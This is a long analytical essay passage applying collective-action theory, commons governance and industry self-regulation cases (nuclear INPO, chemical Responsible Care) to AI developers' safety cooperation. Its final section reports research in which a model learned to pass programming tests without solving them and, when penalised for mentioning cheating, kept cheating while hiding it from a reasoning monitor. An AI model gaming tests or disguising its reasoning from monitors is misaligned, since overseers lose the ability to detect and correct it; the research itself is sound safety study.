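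When returns accelerate, an all-or-none contract can solve the problem. In Oliver and colleagues' main example, homeowners need $100,000 for a lawyer to save their local school. One of them, Jones, will lose $30,000 if the school closes, and has $10,000 to give. If he gives it alone, it raises the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. Under an all-or-none contract, everyone gets their money back unless the group raises the full amount. If it does, the school is saved, and Jones is $20,000 better off than if it had closed. Developers could likewise promise to hold back only if all the others do, but checking whether a rival has stopped training is much harder than checking a bank balance.

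Inequality can also get a group started. Olson pointed out that one member may have enough at stake to provide the whole collective good alone. Members' resources matter too. Where returns accelerate as contributions grow, only a large contribution reaches the point where returns are high, so a rich member may gain by contributing when a poorer member with more at stake would not.

Too much inequality harms collective action, however. Marwell, Oliver and Prahl give two reasons in *Social Networks and Collective Action* (1988). If most members already have enough resources to contribute, spreading the same total less evenly leaves fewer who can. And when members differ in both interest and resources, those who care most may lack the resources to act. Among AI developers, the company with the longest lead could slow down most easily, but it may not be the most worried about the danger.

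### Group size and the links that matter

Olson expected large groups to do worse than small ones, but the earlier example of a shared test suite showed that this depends on whether each member's benefit shrinks as the group grows. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue that large groups do better when a good costs the same however many people use it. Suppose one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole fee for connecting a computer centre to an international network. The chance of getting connected is then about 10% for a centre with 10 users, about 60% for one with 100, and almost 100% for one with 1,000.

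A larger group may also need fewer contributors. If everyone gives $5, it takes 25 people to pay for a $125 program. Oliver and Marwell kept the average at $5 but assumed a few people would give much more than the rest. As few as 15 people could then pay for the program in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more unusually generous people.

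Restraint is different because every new developer is one more company that has to hold back, so Olson's prediction still applies. As the number of AI developers grows, the chance that somebody supplies a useful test should rise, while a pause should become harder to arrange.

The few large contributors still have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell argue that links among those few matter more than the size of the group or the links among everyone who would benefit. Five people who would each give $1 million to a museum can act together if they know one another, no matter how many other people would enjoy visiting it.

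Marwell and colleagues simulated groups with different patterns of direct links. As they expected, more links improved a group's prospects. They were surprised that groups also did better when a few members held most of the links. An organiser who knows many people can approach those who would give the most. But a group may then depend on one well-connected person, and if that person is incompetent or uninterested, nobody else is in a position to take over.

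### Hierarchy among volunteers

Peer production is a hard case for structural theories, because Benkler explains it by contributors' freedom to choose their own tasks. In *The limits of peer production*, Kreiss, Finn and Turner (2011) argue that this freedom leaves much of the power in place and makes it harder to challenge. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who feared bureaucracy but also saw that its written rules limit the whims of people in charge. An employee fired unfairly can appeal to rules or go to court, but a volunteer whose work a project leader rejects can usually only leave. Linux, for example, relied for years on its founder, Linus Torvalds, to make the main decisions and choose whom to trust with the others.

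Kreiss and colleagues also point out that volunteers rely on institutions outside the project. In one study they cite, more than 90% of Wikipedia's administrators had at least some college education, and 44% were students. Universities had trained many of the volunteers and were indirectly supporting their work. Kreiss and colleagues base their argument on other people's research and don't measure how often informal leaders treat contributors unfairly. Still, their argument is a reason to ask who decides which contributions a shared safety project accepts, even if anyone may submit one.

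*Institutional and Entrepreneurial Engagement in Commons-Based Peer Production* (Wang and Cheliotis, 2016) measured how far the links between musicians in two online communities centred on a few people. On ccMixter, members remixed any track they liked. On Kompoz, members started projects and decided which contributions to keep. The study drew a link from each musician to everyone who built on that musician's track or joined that musician's project.

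| | ccMixter | Kompoz |
|---|---|---|
| Active contributors in the network | 1,697 | 1,357 |
| Concentration of outgoing links (100% if all come from one person) | 21.0% | 10.9% |
| Links that run both ways | 2.4% | 8.4% |

ccMixter, the looser community, was more centralised than Kompoz. Both were more centralised than any of 1,000 random networks with the same density of links, so a small core emerged with or without formal roles. The difference between the two communities is less certain, because ccMixter's administrators ran contests in which many members remixed the same track, and these probably account for much of its concentration. In a statistical model of small clusters of members, the difference was slightly reversed, with several unconnected people more likely to gather around one member on Kompoz.

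### Acting without a headquarters

Olson thought most groups needed a formal organisation to find members and coordinate them. *Reconceptualizing Collective Action in the Contemporary Media Environment* (Bimber, Flanagin and Stohl, 2005) argues that they needed one mainly because communication was expensive. In 1999, groups from several countries used email, websites and chat rooms to organise protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, without central funding or a fixed leadership. The international campaign to ban landmines had no central office either, though its members also relied on meetings and personal contacts.

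Bimber and colleagues also question whether people always face a clear choice between contributing and free riding, since someone who answers a question on a public forum may add to a common store of knowledge without intending to. They therefore describe collective action as people making their private interests or knowledge visible to others who share them. AI researchers do this when they post a flaw they have found or sign a petition alongside staff of rival companies.

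Easy communication helps less with shared precautions and restraint. The heads of a few AI companies have never had much trouble finding one another. They need to agree on terms and check that the others are keeping to them, and easy communication does not give outsiders access to data centres to check compliance.

### The AI industry as a network

No AI company is the single large member that can supply a good for everyone else. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are so closely matched that it is hard to say which of them has a lead to give up.

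The leading companies have many links besides the staff who move between them. Nvidia sells chips to most of them. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. Google also competes with Anthropic. The research organisation METR and the British government's AI Security Institute have each tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

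Marwell and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a company or institution with links to every developer could be a good organiser. Nvidia is well placed but earns more when developers buy more chips, so it has little reason to ask them to slow down. Evaluators have more interest in safety and can compare practices across companies, but they depend on developers for access. Investors have influence over management, though an investor in one company may lose money if a rival gets ahead.

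The Chinese developers have fewer of these links, and several of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the models and remove their safeguards. These less connected developers matter most when the leading developers want to hold back.

### How long a leading group could hold back

If the leaders slow down and the outsiders do not, the slowdown can last until the outsiders catch up. Let *L* be the number of months the outsiders need to reach the leaders' present level. If the leaders slow to a fraction *v* of the outsiders' pace, the outsiders catch up after *L*/(1 − *v*) months. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which gives a rough range for *L*.

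| Leaders' pace, compared with outsiders' | Time until outsiders draw level from 6 months behind | Time until outsiders draw level from 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half as fast | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters as fast | 24 months | 48 months |

If all the leaders paused for six weeks, the minimum delay Anthropic announced, they would use up a quarter of a six-month lead, and a year's pause would use up all of a twelve-month lead. Such a pause could still be worthwhile, because a shared rule with at most 12 months of delay lowered the risk considerably in Gan's model. But his model assumes that all developers follow the rule, and the leaders would get less from a delay if outsiders continued at full speed.

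These times could be too long or too short. Amodei runs one of the leading companies, and his range describes the largest gaps, so the usual lead may be shorter. The gap also differs by task, as Alibaba's ninth place for front-end programming showed. But outsiders learn from the leaders' published research and from their models' answers. If the leaders also released less, the outsiders might slow down too, and the lead would last longer than the times in the table.

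### Predictions

Threshold models predict that precautions will spread in bursts, and that an early adopter's withdrawal will do more damage than a late adopter's. Researchers could test this by asking developers in advance which rivals would have to adopt a precaution before they would. The predictions fail if developers regularly stay out even when their stated conditions are met, or if the order in which companies join and leave does not affect the result.

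Critical mass theory predicts that a few large contributors will supply most shared findings, while restraint will tend to come from several developers at once or not at all. Developers should therefore make conditional promises more often about restraint than about shared tests. Evidence that developers adopted restraint one at a time, each at a loss and without expecting the others to follow, would count against the theory.

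If links matter, a precaution should reach developers that share evaluators, investors or suppliers with an early adopter before it reaches otherwise similar companies that don't. As open safety projects grow, control over which contributions are accepted should also concentrate in a small core of people, even if they have no formal roles.

The leading companies will probably become less willing to hold back as outsiders close the gap, and more willing if the gap widens. If the leaders kept up a pause after Chinese or open-weight models had overtaken them, and no law or agreement with the outsiders required it, that would be evidence against this prediction.

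## Common rules, monitoring and penalties

Groups without a large or generous member can still write and enforce their own rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that do this for fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals, where users face the same temptation as the herders described earlier. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, she rejected the view that only governments or private owners can prevent overuse. In laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous players took too much from a common pool. Players who could talk took less and earned more together, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage resources better than users do.

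### Eight principles and a Spanish canal

In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and proposed eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. One of her cases was the irrigated plain around Valencia, Spain, where farmers have shared river water under their own rules since the Middle Ages.

1. The group settles who may use the resource and where the resource ends. In Valencia the right to water belongs to particular plots of land, so everyone knows who is entitled to it.
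2. The rules fit local conditions, and what members receive is in proportion to what they put in. Valencia's farmers take turns along each canal, and in a severe drought the crops in greatest need come first.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them. The farmers on each canal elect the officer who runs it.
4. Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and according to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, they are often users themselves or answer to them. The canals employ guards, but the farmer whose turn comes next also watches the one before him.
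5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence. Most fines in Valencia have been modest.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The farmers' water court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, hears cases without lawyers and decides them on the spot.
7. The government lets the users organise themselves. Spanish law recognises the water court's decisions.
8. In a large system, small groups are nested inside bigger ones. Each canal runs its own affairs, and the elected heads of the canals together make up the court.

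Monitoring is normally a collective action problem of its own, because one person does the work of catching a cheat and everyone benefits. In Valencia, the next farmer in line has a private reason to monitor. He is already there waiting for water, and he has to wait longer if the farmer ahead of him overruns his turn.

Easy monitoring also explains why small fines can be enough. Suppose an extra hour of water is worth €20 to a farmer. If he expects to be caught nine times in ten, cheating would lose him money on average with a fine of €23, but if he expects to be caught once in fifty times, the fine has to be more than €1,000.

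*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies and found them well supported. It also split three of the principles in two. For example, it separated who may use a resource from where the resource ends, since a group can settle one without the other. The review is good evidence about villages and natural resources, but the users in these cases are often neighbours who depend on the resource for their living. Companies competing for customers may behave differently.

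### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The nuclear inspection body mentioned earlier is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first in-depth account of the change that followed and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating between full reviews by 18 to 25 specialists and visits by smaller teams. The inspectors watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law. They give the plant an overall score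 from 1 to 5 and present their findings to the utility's chief executive. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's operating data for signs of decline.

This work takes about 375 staff and $110 million a year, and most of the money comes from members' dues. Many of the inspectors come from other utilities, which were due to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Members must also report events at their plants, the most urgent within six working days. INPO then sends the lessons to all the other members. Its most serious warnings contain recommendations that every plant has to act on.

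INPO puts increasing pressure on weak plants. It first watches them more closely and helps them write a recovery plan. If the managers do not respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and then with its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. Embarrassment adds to the pressure, because the industry's chief executives meet privately once a year and see a ranking from best performer to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*.

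Outsiders make this pressure harder to ignore. The utilities' mutual insurer receives the inspection reports, and the results affect premiums. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility to report it and, if the utility does not, makes sure that the NRC finds out. The reports otherwise stay confidential, because INPO believes plant staff would not speak frankly if the public could read them.

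Private pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 the company's president forwarded to the NRC a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors had found clear evidence of decline in December 1984. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest score. Pate met privately with the company's two top executives in April 1986, and the score improved to 4 after an inspection that October.

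On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company then investigated and heard allegations that essentially every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the regulator no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. INPO gave the plant another 5 that September, and in January Pate took his criticisms to a committee of the company's board. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

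INPO had therefore identified the problem 27 months before the shutdown, but its warnings didn't fix it. The higher score less than five months before the shutdown suggests that inspectors can miss how people behave between visits.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the American chemical industry, launched the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies were supposed to keep reducing waste, but the codes did not specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress.

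King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members at any one time, and the rest were the comparison group.

They measured each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals and gave more weight to the more dangerous ones, based on how large a spill has to be before companies must report it. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry, and recorded how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

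Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began. In the main comparison they also improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis found no statistically significant difference, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left along the way. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

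The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, but this does not show that the programme worked, because non-members improved faster after 1990 than before and members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it. A less damning possibility, which they also mention, is that members reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, meaning they looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy improvements left.

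The study measured only toxic emissions. King and Lenox note that members may have improved more in other respects, and they left accidents to future research. Companies have stronger reasons of their own to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions, because an explosion can injure their workers and destroy their equipment, while routine emissions mostly affect people outside the plant.

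The industry has since changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied to King and Lenox that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outside verifiers would check a new security programme. The trade journalist Basta later described compliance and auditing as mandatory. King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether the audits reduced pollution.

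### What separates the two industries

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three ways such programmes go wrong. Companies with something to hide join to improve their reputation (adverse selection), members do less than they promised because nobody checks (moral hazard), and companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it (free riding). Responsible Care was open to all three, while INPO had some defence against each. The table describes Responsible Care as it was in King and Lenox's study. The information on INPO's membership comes from *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* in the Oil & Gas Journal.

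| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities (around 2011) | 130 to 160 companies |
| Who checks | Visiting teams of staff and peers | Each company checks itself |
| Heaviest pressure | Suspension, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Expulsion, which the association had never used |
| Political lobbying | None | A main purpose of the association |

The regulator's presence probably mattered a great deal, because every utility knew that INPO could pass its assessments to the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO had done so only twice, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

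Lobbying can weaken standards even when the association writing them has plenty of expertise. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for oil companies and also lobbied for them. An industry representative told the commission that the standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could easily meet. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission blamed this gap on differences in culture and regulation, of which the standards were only a part.

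Nuclear utilities also had less reason to hide things from one another, because many were regulated monopolies that didn't compete for customers. Some now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information. This is mildly encouraging for AI, though the claim comes from the organisation that runs the sharing.

It is hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's improvement INPO caused. Unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer since its early years, but all American nuclear utilities belong to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Over the same decades, the NRC also supervised the plants and operators gained experience. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but companies chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nash also observes that trade associations tend to write such codes in industries that the public already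 distrusts. Public pressure might therefore have improved safety without a code.

The two cases also differ in several ways, so we can't tell from them which feature made the difference. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. INPO had all three, but it also had few members and little competition among them. AI developers are also few, but they compete more with each other.

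### The principles applied to AI developers

Valencia's farmers lose their own crops if the water runs out. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, and an association can do that by changing public opinion without changing how companies behave. AI developers are in between, because a disaster would hurt them but most of the harm would probably fall on other people.

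They could meet the first principle for now because the list of frontier developers is short, but keeping it complete would be harder. Even INPO has had little contact with some of the companies designing new reactors, particularly very small ones, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). A reactor at least needs a licence before it can run, whereas a new AI company can start from a model whose weights someone else has published.

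Rules can be partly fitted to each developer. INPO charges dues according to how many plants and reactors a member has, and AI developers could likewise pay for inspections according to their computing power. Tests could depend on what a model can do. Restraint would be harder to share fairly, because the same six-week delay might make one company lose first place and make little difference to another.

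There are so few AI developers that giving them a say in the rules would be easy. But they might write rules they already meet, which is also a concern about the planned AI standards body. People who would be harmed by an accident would have no say unless someone gave them one. INPO has a council of outside advisers, but only utility executives and its own chief executive sit on its board.

Monitoring is the hardest principle to meet. Fishermen can see one another's boats and count the catch in the harbour, but a developer can train a model and use it internally for months without its rivals knowing. INPO monitored nuclear plants by sending one company's engineers to inspect another's plant. AI developers would resist this, because a visiting engineer might learn how a rival trains its models. Independent evaluators with access to unreleased models are a more realistic option, provided they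 report soon enough for other developers to respond.

If evaluators had enough access to detect cheating, penalties could start small, with a private warning followed by a letter to the board. Without that access, only very large penalties would deter cheating, as in the example of the farmer. A graduated scale also assumes that the group will survive the first offence, which may not be true of the most serious breaches. Competition law also limits how far companies can punish one another, as King and Lenox note of the chemical industry. The heaviest penalties would probably have to come from governments, insurers, large customers or suppliers of computing power.

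Disputes between AI developers would be slower to settle than those in Valencia, where the judges are farmers who know the canals, because developers disagree about what counts as dangerous and much of the evidence is secret. An expert panel with confidential access to that evidence could still make decisions. The nuclear industry has an independent board that can put a utility's training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

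How far governments tolerate agreements among developers depends on what the developers agree to do. The American government has encouraged common safety controls through the White House accord, but a private agreement to delay products could look like a cartel.

The nuclear industry offers a precedent for nesting. INPO also runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include two Chinese power companies, so American and Chinese operators already belong to the same inspection system. A similar arrangement could connect national groups of AI developers. But INPO reports that American export controls have reduced what it can share abroad, and governments guard frontier AI at least as closely as reactor technology.

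### Predictions

If safety rules need outside checks and penalties to work, developers that open their precautions to inspectors and face penalties for failing will improve more than developers that assess themselves. The prediction is wrong if self-assessed developers improve just as much in areas that customers and the public can't see. Researchers should compare how the same precautions change in both groups over the same period, because all developers might be getting safer anyway.

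A voluntary code without penalties should attract companies with weak records at least as readily as careful ones. If careful AI developers were consistently the first to join such codes, and members then improved faster than similar non-members, Responsible Care would be a poor guide to AI.

Private warnings will probably be enough to make most developers change course. A developer whose executives deny the problem will probably do so only if a regulator, insurer, major customer or its own board steps in. Repeated cases in which such a developer changed course after only private criticism from inspectors would be evidence against this prediction.

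An association that also lobbies for AI companies will probably adopt standards that nearly all its members already meet. Outsiders could test this prediction by recording each member's practices before the vote. It would be false if such an association regularly adopted rules that required expensive changes from most members.

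## Shared practice among the people who build AI

An engineer from one nuclear utility can judge another utility's control room only if engineers at both largely agree on what good work is. Practice-based accounts try to explain where that agreement comes from.

The sociologist Barry Barnes made the basic argument in a 2001 essay, which a reader's notes, *Practice as collective action* (2021), quote at length. One of his examples is cavalry riding in formation. Every rider has the habit of riding, but riders who each followed their own habits would soon drift apart. The cavalry stays in formation because each rider watches the others and keeps adjusting.

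Barnes was answering Stephen Turner, a theorist who thought the idea of a shared practice led to a dilemma. If a practice is a single thing that all its members possess, nobody has explained how it passes unchanged from one person to the next. If it isn't, there are only separate people whose habits happen to be similar. Barnes replied that both options leave out how people adjust to one another. Riders with identical habits, or with the same mental picture of a formation, would still drift apart if they ignored one another. He added that even one person's routine is less automatic than it looks, since someone who catches the same bus every morning has to make small corrections on the way.

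Developers have to keep adjusting the tests they use to check AI models for danger. A test that was hard for last year's model may be trivial for this year's, so a developer that kept running it out of habit would learn little. Researchers work out what counts as an adequate test partly by seeing which tests others run and criticise, and the standard changes as they do. Barnes held that people learn a shared practice by carrying it out, and that this is one reason practices change.

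### How newcomers learn the standards

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger described this kind of learning in *Situated Learning* (1991). They compared how people became midwives in Yucatán, tailors in Liberia, quartermasters in the American navy, supermarket butchers and sober members of Alcoholics Anonymous. Newcomers usually began with small tasks that were useful but would do little harm if done badly. The tailors' apprentices sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs before they learned to cut cloth. By then they had handled enough finished garments to recognize a good one.

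Apprentices also need to see experienced people at work. Some of the butchers' apprentices spent their days at a wrapping machine, out of sight of the people cutting the meat, and learned little about cutting.

Newcomers to open-source projects can follow a similar path from the edge to the centre. Spaeth and Niederhöfer (2021), in *User Motivation in Peer Production*, review research in which newcomers first read other people's discussions, then contribute a little, and sometimes join the core group. In one of the studies, newcomers who wanted to be accepted hurried through dull maintenance jobs to prove themselves. Core members help educate newcomers and can also put pressure on people who break the group's norms.

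A new researcher at an AI company might likewise start by running someone else's tests and learn from colleagues' comments which claims need more evidence. But secrecy limits what researchers can learn from other companies, much as working at the wrapping machine limited what the apprentices could learn. They can read a rival's published report but cannot watch the rival's staff decide whether a worrying result should delay a release. Standards shared across companies are therefore more likely to concern published work than internal decisions.

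### What a list of motives leaves out

Most researchers, like Benkler with his three kinds of reward, have explained open-source work by listing what contributors get from it. In *Carrots and Rainbows*, von Krogh, Haefliger and colleagues (2012) reviewed 40 papers of this kind and sorted the motives into ten groups, including fun, learning, reputation and pay. They accept that these motives matter, but argue that listing them mostly explains how much people contribute. It does little to explain why the software is often so good, why some contributors keep going for years, or why programmers set up new organisations and licences.

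Their alternative comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who gave the example of a child who plays chess because an adult offers sweets for winning. The child has every reason to cheat until they care about playing well, at which point cheating defeats the purpose. MacIntyre called the sweets an external good and playing well a good internal to chess, because nobody can achieve it without meeting the game's standards. Similarly, a researcher who wants only a reassuring safety report could pick easy tests, but those tests are useless to a researcher who wants to know whether the model is dangerous.

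According to von Krogh and colleagues, people who join a practice gradually adopt its standards and come to see their work as part of a consistent life. This is why programmers work to make code "beautiful" even though users will never notice. It also helps explain why they turn on people who violate the standards. Someone suspected of unlawfully selling the group's code may receive furious messages and lose the right to change it.

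*Carrots and Rainbows* proposes this theory without testing it, but some of the studies in Spaeth and Niederhöfer's review fit it. In a survey of Linux developers, seeing oneself as a Linux developer best predicted weekly hours spent on Linux. People who contributed because they felt they owed something tended to stop once they had repaid it. Most of the open-source studies found that pay increased contributions, but pay tended to weaken people's other motives where the community had strong norms against payment.

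An individualist can reply that identity and duty are two more rewards on the list. That reply works for a person whose motives are already settled. Benkler himself allowed that the effect of a payment depends on the setting. For example, an offer of money would offend a dinner host. The practice-based account is about how a setting comes to have that effect and how newcomers learn what would offend the people in it.

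### How a standard could outlast an employer

For AI developers, the mechanism would have four steps:

1. Researchers build and test models together and learn from the results what can go wrong.
2. They come to agree on what careful work includes, such as reporting the tests a model failed.
3. They correct one another when work falls short, through comments on a draft, a refusal to put their name on it or public criticism.
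4. When they change jobs, they expect the same standard from their new colleagues.

Senior people in the AI industry often move between companies. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a younger company.

In Amodei's story, recruits explain their choice to the companies they turned down. This works even if researchers' preferences are fixed, but a company could then ignore a preference by paying more. On the practice-based account, a researcher who takes the higher salary still thinks the work is bad and will probably argue with colleagues about it.

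### Explaining after the event

If researchers publish their tests, a theorist can say that publishing is part of their practice, and if they stop, that the practice has changed. Because this account fits both outcomes, it doesn't explain either of them. Barnes made a related complaint about other practice theorists. He pointed out that a cavalry troop doesn't charge twice a week just because it knows how to, and that to understand a charge one has to know what the riders are trying to achieve. He compared a practice to a power that people use when they have reason to. Even if we know that a company's staff can test a model well, we still don't know whether the company will let them.

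This leads to a second objection, that practice theories neglect owners. An AI company owns the computers, the model weights and the test results. It can set the release date, forbid publication and fire employees who object.

The best reply includes the owners in the theory. MacIntyre argued that a practice needs institutions to support it, as medicine needs hospitals, but that institutions also compete for money and status and can corrupt the practice. Von Krogh and colleagues describe Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where his colleagues freely shared their code. In the 1980s MIT licensed some of the code to a company, which shut out the code's original authors. Stallman could have taken a well-paid job writing secret software, but he instead founded the Free Software Foundation and wrote a licence that keeps a program open to everyone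 who uses it.

On this version of the theory, owners may well win inside their own organisation. The theory predicts that people with strong standards will then try to change the organisation, leave it or build another. An observer can test this prediction by writing down the standards before the conflict starts. *Carrots and Rainbows* also criticises MacIntyre for assuming that managers care only about money. Many senior managers at AI companies are researchers themselves, which blurs the line between the practice and its owners.

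Leaving an employer to build an alternative is harder in AI than it was in software in the 1980s. Richard Stallman could write programs without an employer. A researcher who resigns from a frontier developer cannot rebuild its data centres, and will probably need another large investor who also wants quick results.

### System cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how the model behaves, what dangers the developer tested for and what it did about them. The idea began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a short standard document for machine-learning models. OpenAI published a much longer document for GPT-4 in March 2023 and called it a system card. Anthropic and Google also made such reports a normal part of major releases, and the larger ones now compare a model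 with the limits in the company's safety framework.

Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the 2019 paper, in 2021. The format didn't protect her job, but Google and its competitors kept using it after she left.

Companies have published cards late or not at all when they were in a hurry. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a card, though it presented the model as the best in the world.

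Researchers at rival companies publicly objected to the Grok release. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless and a break with what other major developers did. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release, though the timing does not prove that the criticism prompted it. The criticism looks like mutual correction across company lines, but Barak and Marks were criticising a competitor, so an individualist can also explain their posts.

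Staff therefore invented and defended the format, while managers decided when to use it. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the largest models to publish a report with each new model. This will make the practice harder to study, because a company that publishes a card may now only be obeying the law. Anything the reports contain beyond the legal minimum will be better evidence.

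### Testing a rival's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models for dangerous behaviour. Each gave the other access with some external safeguards switched off, and both published their findings that August.

Some results were unflattering to the company that reported them. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as its own models or better in most of the simulated situations, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. A company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen gentler tests, but both knew the exercise covered models already on sale, so neither was risking a launch.

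Researchers designed and ran the tests, but they needed their managers' permission. While the reports were being prepared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, which it described as standard industry practice. The testing continued despite the commercial dispute only because Anthropic chose to allow it.

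Google, Meta and xAI did not take part. Anthropic called the exercise a pilot in the title of its report, and neither company committed to a regular schedule. One-sided testing is easier to continue because it doesn't need the rival's cooperation, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence of shared practice than a second exchange with safeguards switched off would be. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic's researchers ran Petri, an automated testing tool, on 14 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

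### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other models can check this text for signs that the model is planning to cheat. Some researchers think developers should not train a model by penalising what it writes there, because this could teach the model to disguise its reasoning, and the text would then no longer be useful for detecting cheating.

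OpenAI followed a version of this rule when it launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published experimental evidence for the rule in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to pass tests without solving the problems. A second model that read the first model's reasoning caught about 95% of the most blatant cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. When they penalised the first model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it kept cheating but often stopped writing about it.

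That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). It recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning and consider the results when deciding how to train the model. It does not call for a complete ban on training the reasoning, so the shared standard is looser than the slogan.

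The Chinese company DeepSeek had not followed the rule. According to its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, it judged whether the whole response, including the reasoning, was harmless in the last stage of training. It had also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language. DeepSeek did this before the American researchers made their case, when the norm hardly existed.

Anthropic has broken the rule by accident. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring software access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of trial-and-error training episodes. The disclosure is some evidence that the norm is real, because Anthropic treated the mistake as something its peers would want to know about, and outsiders would probably never have found it. The error also shows that staff can share a standard and still fail to meet it without better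 internal checks.

Researchers have done most to spread this norm, but managers have helped too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the March paper. The norm has been fairly easy to keep so far because developers mainly care about the answer. It will be harder to keep if penalising the reasoning, or replacing it with something people can't read, makes models much more capable.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

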